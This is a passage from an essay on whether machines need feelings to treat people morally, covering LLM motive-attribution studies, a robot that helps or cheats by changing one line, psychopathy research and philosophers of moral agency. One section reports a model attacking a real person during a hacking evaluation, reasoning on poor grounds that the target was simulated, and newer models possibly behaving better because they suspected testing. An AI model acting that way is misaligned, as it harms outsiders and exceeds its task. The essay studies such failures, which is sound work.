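To make moral judgements, a model needs to get motives right as well as beliefs. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, used a story in which Dr Bauer learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment he never gave. Dr Bauer either keeps quiet or reports it to the clinic, the authorities or a newspaper. People and models rated how far Dr Bauer acted from duty, concern for others, self-interest or a wish to harm the colleague.

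When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, the model Gemma 4 12B rated his concern for others about one point higher than people did on a six-point scale, and his self-interest about one point lower. It also rated his wish to harm lower than people did. Four Claude models and five models from other companies showed broadly the same pattern. But when Dr Bauer kept quiet, Gemma rated his sense of duty and concern for others lower than people did.

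The difference was larger when people and the model could name motives freely. In a similar story about an insurance company, between 8% and 16% of people's answers mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues, compared with at most 1% of Gemma's. When the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, between 55% and 93% of Gemma's answers mentioned such a motive. So the model can attribute malice but rarely does unless the story gives a reason for it.

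A model might represent malice internally but have learned to leave it out of its answers. To check, Wu and Shi trained probes on short texts that state why someone acted, then compared the probes' readings from inside Gemma with Gemma's ratings. On their scale, 1 is the level for texts that state the motive outright and 0 is the level for texts that state an opposite one. The table gives the results for the case in which Dr Bauer reported the fraud within the clinic.

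| Motive | Inside the model | In its rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Wish to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 |

The differences for self-interest and harm are too small to be reliable, so there is no sign that Gemma represented a suspicion that its answers left out. But it rated Dr Bauer as considerably more virtuous than the probes indicated, and as more dutiful than people who the texts said were acting from duty. Engineers might correct this exaggeration by adjusting the model's answers, but not the missing suspicion, because the model represents little suspicion. When Wu and Shi strengthened the internal signal for malice, Gemma's ratings of both selfish motives rose to the human level, but its rating of concern for others, which was already too high, rose too. Wu and Shi could look inside only one model, so the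 others may have the same bias for different reasons.

Dr Bauer is fictional, so nobody can say whether the people or the models judged him correctly. People may be too cynical about whistleblowers. Still, a care home manager might ask a model whether a complaint against a nurse could be malicious. The model will probably consider malice if she mentions an old quarrel, but she may be asking because she doesn't know of one.

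Agreement about verdicts can hide this kind of difference. In earlier work by Wu and Shi, five models ranked Dr Bauer's moral character in the same order as people did across the four versions of the story, despite disagreeing about his motives. Identifying a motive correctly also doesn't show how much weight a model gives it when the outcome is bad. Testing that would require stories like those about Grace and the white powder.

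Models also tend to assume that people are more rational than they really are. Wu and Shi compare this finding with their own because both involve idealising people. A robot that overestimates how rational people are could misjudge what they want when they give in to temptation, as Alice did at the doughnut shop.

Kim and colleagues (2026) find that mindreading in language models can be separated from the models' claims about their own minds. Wu and Shi note that training can suppress those claims without removing a model's theory of mind. So a companion program that denies having feelings may be just as good at recognising Ruth's. This separation fits the view that mindreading consists of applying knowledge about minds, but it doesn't refute the simulation account, since a model could use its own states to simulate Ruth while denying that it has any.

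## Is it enough to represent other minds, or must the machine care or feel?

A model of other minds can be used to harm people as well as help them. To cheat someone out of her savings, a swindler has to work out what she wants, whom she trusts and what she hasn't noticed, and a good nurse needs much the same information. Something else has to direct the model towards helping, and philosophers and engineers disagree about whether that requires feelings.

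### One changed line

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) show how little may separate the two uses. They imagine a woman playing a shell game against a swindler, with a robot assistant called Walter that can see through the cups. In their laboratory version, two humanoid robots move around a floor marked with two "buttons". One robot plays the woman and the other plays Walter, and only Walter knows which button wins.

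About once a second, Walter considers five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, and pointing to either button. To predict the results, it assumes that the woman wants the button she is heading towards, and that she will go to any button it points out. It then scores where each of them would end up:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the distance from the losing button. Standing on that button scores about 0.08, and standing well away from it scores almost 1. One line of code determines whose score counts.

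| Version of Walter | What it maximises | If she heads for the losing button | If she heads for the winning button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Her score | Points to the winning button | Does nothing |
| Competitive | Its own score | Goes to the winning button itself | Goes to the winning button itself |
| Aggressive | Minus her score | Does nothing | Points to the losing button |

The aggressive version of Walter gains nothing from the woman's loss. It uses the same assumption about her trust as the ethical version, so the more she trusts Walter, the easier it is to help or cheat her.

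Vanderelst and Winfield consider making robots confirm their ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check fails. They doubt that this would stop a determined designer or hacker, and conclude that preventing misuse is a job for the law. Their result is unsurprising because Walter's predictions and values are in separate parts of the program, so a programmer can change one without changing the other. A machine that had learned both together might be harder to corrupt.

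Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, hopes that nobody could remove a machine's ethics and leave its intelligence intact. If engineers add ethical principles to a finished intelligence, someone else presumably can do this. But a machine might instead learn to respond to ethically relevant facts as part of learning about the world in general, and removing that ability might then damage the rest of its thinking. Railton cites psychopathy as evidence from human beings.

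### Understanding without concern

Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that includes impulsiveness, manipulativeness and a callous disregard for others. In the popular picture, a psychopath reads people perfectly but doesn't care about them. Psychologists distinguish *cognitive empathy*, which is understanding what others think and feel, from *affective empathy*, which is sharing their feelings. Cognitive empathy is largely the same as mindreading.

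Shukla and Upadhyay (2025), in *Cold hearts and dark minds*, combined 14 studies totalling 5,328 people, none of them patients. People with stronger psychopathic traits reported less affective empathy. The correlation was −0.35, so the traits account for about 12% of the variation in affective empathy. Earlier findings on cognitive empathy were contradictory.

Most of those studies relied on questionnaires, and people who say they understand others may be wrong. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 studies that instead gave mindreading tasks to a total of 7,463 people. Those with stronger psychopathic traits did worse on average, both on tasks about thoughts and on tasks about feelings, so the popular picture is at least too simple.

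The testing method makes a large difference. *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* (2026) used both a questionnaire and a performance test. The table gives the correlations with psychopathic traits, after allowing for age and gender.

| Measure | Understanding feelings | Sharing feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | −0.55 | −0.39 |
| Performance test | −0.04 | −0.35 |

People with stronger psychopathic traits described themselves as poor at understanding others but showed no such weakness when tested. Even their lack of shared feeling is disputed. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* quotes a review of 66 studies of people assessed with the standard clinical checklist. The review found little evidence that psychopathy goes with a lack of empathy. The research supports only the conclusion that some people seem to understand feelings about as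 well as anyone else while sharing them less.

Song and colleagues' result fits Railton's suggestion that disregarding others impairs a person's thinking. Railton cites research in which psychopaths had trouble with attention, self-control and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves. But these are correlations, and the causation could run the other way, since someone who often misreads people may come to care less about them. Railton accepts that coolly manipulative people can be quite intelligent and do well for a long time by exploiting everyone else's trust. He argues, though, that a community of such people couldn't build up that trust or learn much together. This may well be true, but a manipulative robot in a care home would only need residents who already trusted it.

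### Knowing that the target is real

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of language models when one of them, Anthropic's Mythos 5, attacked a real person who had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that no real-world harm resulted. During the attack, the model had described its target as simulated, so it might simply have mistaken a real person for a simulated one.

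Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested that explanation in a simulation. They edited the model's working notes, adding up to 16 pieces of information which suggested or stated that the person was real and unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue or asked it about the person. After about four additions, its answers usually described an attack as harmful and outside its task, but even with all 16 it attacked in every run. An explicit instruction not to attack had much more effect, though the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

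While attacking, Mythos 5 often argued on poor grounds that the person was simulated, and the poor arguments that the researchers identified all supported the conclusion that would let it continue its task. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", so it would be too simple to say that the model knew and didn't care. Either way, it could give the right answer about the person when asked, but that answer didn't govern what it did, so a designer who tested only its answers would have thought it safe.

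Anthropic's newer Claude models did better in a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted an attack in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted one in 32%, although it usually reasoned that its surroundings were fake. The newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement would remain if the models thought nobody was checking.

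### Giving other people's goals weight

Whether a robot treats Ruth rightly is a different question from whether it is a moral agent, a being that others can hold to moral requirements. A guide dog does the right thing when it stops at a kerb, but nobody would hold it morally responsible if it didn't.

Railton's proposal is mainly about treating people rightly. He thinks a machine can do this without "reliving the experience" of the people it deals with. It must be good at inferring their inner states from their behaviour, and it must give their goals "intrinsic weight" when comparing possible actions. He compares this to translation. The French poet François Villon asked where the snows of "antan" had gone, and a good program can choose "yesteryear" over the flat "previous years" without feeling nostalgia.

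Giving Ruth's goals intrinsic weight means that they still count after she stops being useful to the care company. If the company instead programmed its robot to please her because contented residents renew their contracts, the robot would no longer have a reason to treat her well once her family gave notice.

But a positive weight may be too small to change what the machine does. Suppose a robot multiplies the effect on Ruth by a weight w and adds the result to the value of completing its task. Waking her would let it finish the medicine round on time, which is worth 10, but the effect on her would be −4. The robot wakes her if 10 − 4w is greater than zero, so it lets her sleep only if w is more than 2.5. A robot with a weight of 1 cares about Ruth, in Railton's sense, but still wakes her. Mythos 5 may similarly have given its target's interests some weight but its task much more. Designers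 can raise the weight, or rule out certain actions however valuable the task is. Both change how the machine acts on its model of Ruth, and neither requires it to feel anything.

Railton also argues that machines without feelings could make and keep agreements with us. To do so, they would need to control their own behaviour, represent what others want and know, and make commitments. He points out that companies and governments already take on obligations without having a single consciousness or emotions of their own. The comparison only partly holds, because companies consist of people who do have feelings, and an employee's conscience sometimes stops a company from breaking an agreement. Railton himself says that loyalty, guilt and forgiveness greatly improve human cooperation. A machine without them would need some other reason to keep an agreement that no longer suited it, which intrinsic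 weight might provide.

### Can something that feels nothing be moral?

Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that only beings that can feel pleasure and pain can be moral agents. A moral zombie would give to charity, protect the weak and betray its friends just as people do, but it would feel no sympathy or guilt. Véliz thinks algorithms already resemble moral zombies in some respects. A robot might see a woman struggling with her shopping and offer to carry it, which would accord with ethics. But Véliz says the woman's aching arms would not be a *reason* for the robot to help, because nothing matters to it and it would only be following an instruction.

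This argument is about moral agency, and a machine can get someone's shopping home whether or not it is a moral agent. Véliz goes further and rejects Moor's distinction between explicit ethical agents, which reason about ethics, and full ones, which are also conscious. In her view, an agent must be able to feel in order to identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately. This is a claim about what machines can do, so evidence about their behaviour is relevant to it.

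Some of that evidence now counts against her. Véliz wrote that good reasons can't persuade an algorithm and that algorithms can't judge the goals people set for them. People now routinely change a language model's answer by arguing with it. In AISI's simulated scenarios, when Claude Opus 5 didn't go through with an attack, it mostly reasoned that attacking would be harmful or outside its task. Véliz could reply that the model doesn't care about the harm it describes. Even if she is right, it still identified the problem and stopped in those cases.

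Véliz also holds that nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without having felt it. A few people are born unable to feel physical pain, and they can still understand why it is wrong to burn someone. But they do feel fear and grief, so their case shows only that a moral agent needn't have felt the particular harm in question. No human case can show whether someone who had never felt anything would understand.

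*Why machines cannot be moral* (Sparrow, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion by considering what moral decisions are like for the people who make them. In one example, Adam has to decide whether doctors should give his father, who is in a coma, intensive treatment. With it, his father would probably live another ten years in reduced health. Without it, he would probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that imitates a panel of professional ethicists, does what it suggests and sleeps well. Sparrow compares him with Brian, who uses an app to calculate his mortgage payments. Sparrow considers Brian sensible and Adam shallow, because anyone could do Brian's sum for him, whereas the decision about the father is Adam's own, as is any remorse he feels later.

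According to Sparrow, a machine can't make this kind of decision because no decision could be its own in the way this one is Adam's. We can't make sense of guilt ruining a machine's life, or of forgiveness changing it. Sparrow also argues that a machine lacks *moral authority*. We take moral advice seriously partly because of the life the adviser has led, so words that are profound from one person can be banal when printed on a tea towel.

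The story of Adam is persuasive, but he would be almost as shallow if he obeyed a wise friend without thinking. His fault is in how he uses the app's advice, which may still be correct. Sparrow accepts that machines' choices can have better or worse consequences and can show people more or less respect. His argument therefore allows that a care robot can act rightly in most of its work, such as noticing that Ruth is in pain and fetching a nurse. If she asks whether she should stop her treatment, the robot can tell her what the doctors expect and what other patients have considered, much as a book could. But on Sparrow's view, it can't advise her as someone who had faced the same choice could.

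### Machines that can be harmed

Véliz suspects that a machine would need a body like ours to feel anything, since a racing heart and sweating skin are part of how we feel fear. In *Preventing Antisocial Robots*, Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues (2023) propose building a machine roughly like this. They think work on artificial empathy encourages machines to behave like sociopaths because it has concentrated on recognising and performing feelings. They want machines to be vulnerable, so that things can go badly for them. A robot that had to protect its own body might learn what harm is from its own experience, and then recognise harm to others.

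Giving robots vulnerable bodies seems a doubtful way to make them treat people well. People have vulnerable bodies and still hurt each other. Vulnerability also gives a robot interests of its own, and Walter became competitive as soon as only its own result counted. A robot that worried about its battery would have a new reason to leave Ruth waiting. Its designers would still have to make it give weight to her, and Railton thinks they can do that directly. The robot's troubles would also be a poor guide to many of hers, since overheating has little in common with loneliness.

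The proposal is more promising as a route to moral agency. If Véliz is right, a machine that could really suffer would meet a condition that no ordinary program meets. A machine that lived alongside people, and that others could hurt and forgive, would also come closer to what Sparrow asks for, though he suspects it would then be unclear whether it was still a machine. But its designers would have created another being whose welfare counts, and someone would have to look after both Ruth and the robot. An engineer who only wants Ruth to get good care has a strong reason not to build such a machine.

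### Agency without consciousness

In the doctoral thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) denies that a moral agent has to be conscious. In one of Semler's examples, Tommy has destroyed Marvin's house, and what we think of this depends on whether Tommy is a gust of wind, a giraffe or a human being. Semler distinguishes two kinds of moral agent. A *deontic* moral agent is one whose actions can be morally wrong, and a *responsible* moral agent is one that others can also hold responsible for what it does.

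Semler thinks that AI systems could in principle be moral agents, but that existing ones are not agents of either kind. On Semler's account, existing systems have no mental states, so they can't act intentionally, and they have very little of the moral understanding that agency requires. The thesis dates from January 2025, and models have become far more capable since. But the experiments that found records of characters' beliefs inside language models don't refute Semler's view, because a record of what a character believes is not the model's own belief or intention.

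Whether a machine can act intentionally depends largely on how we define intention. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test, someone intends a result if they would have no further reason to act once it was guaranteed. By this test, the aggressive Walter intends the woman to lose, because it would gain nothing by pointing to the wrong button if she were certain to lose anyway. Yet hardly anyone would blame Walter, and Vanderelst and Winfield say responsibility always lies with human beings. The test may be good enough for an inspector who wants to know what a robot is aiming at, but a being must have something more to deserve blame. Semler suggests moral understanding and the ability to respond to moral reasons, and Véliz thinks a being can't have either without feeling.

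This dispute has practical consequences even if the robot behaves perfectly. Véliz points out that if machines aren't moral agents, someone else has to take responsibility for what they do. Sparrow adds that where the stakes are high enough, this may be a strong reason not to use the machines. If the robot gives Ruth the wrong pill, investigators need to look beyond the robot's decision and find out who is responsible for it.

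Semler also challenges the idea that right action and moral agency can be kept entirely apart. Semler thinks handing moral decisions to AI is wrong even when its answers are reliable and accurate, because it replaces what should be a moral action with mere behaviour. This seems too strong for emergencies. If a robot's ranking of casualties saved more lives than a tired doctor's, few patients would want the doctor's ranking just because a moral agent had produced it.

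The argument that a machine must feel is more convincing for actions whose value depends on someone meaning them. Suppose a care home's robot drops the only photograph that Ruth, a resident, has of her husband. It can report the accident, predict how upset she will be and find someone to repair the frame. It can also word an apology well, but an apology is supposed to express regret, which the robot can't do if it feels none. Semler thinks that a machine without consciousness couldn't fill every role in the moral community, even if it were a responsible moral agent. The home's manager could apologise to Ruth in person, and would have reason to, having chosen to let a robot handle her things.
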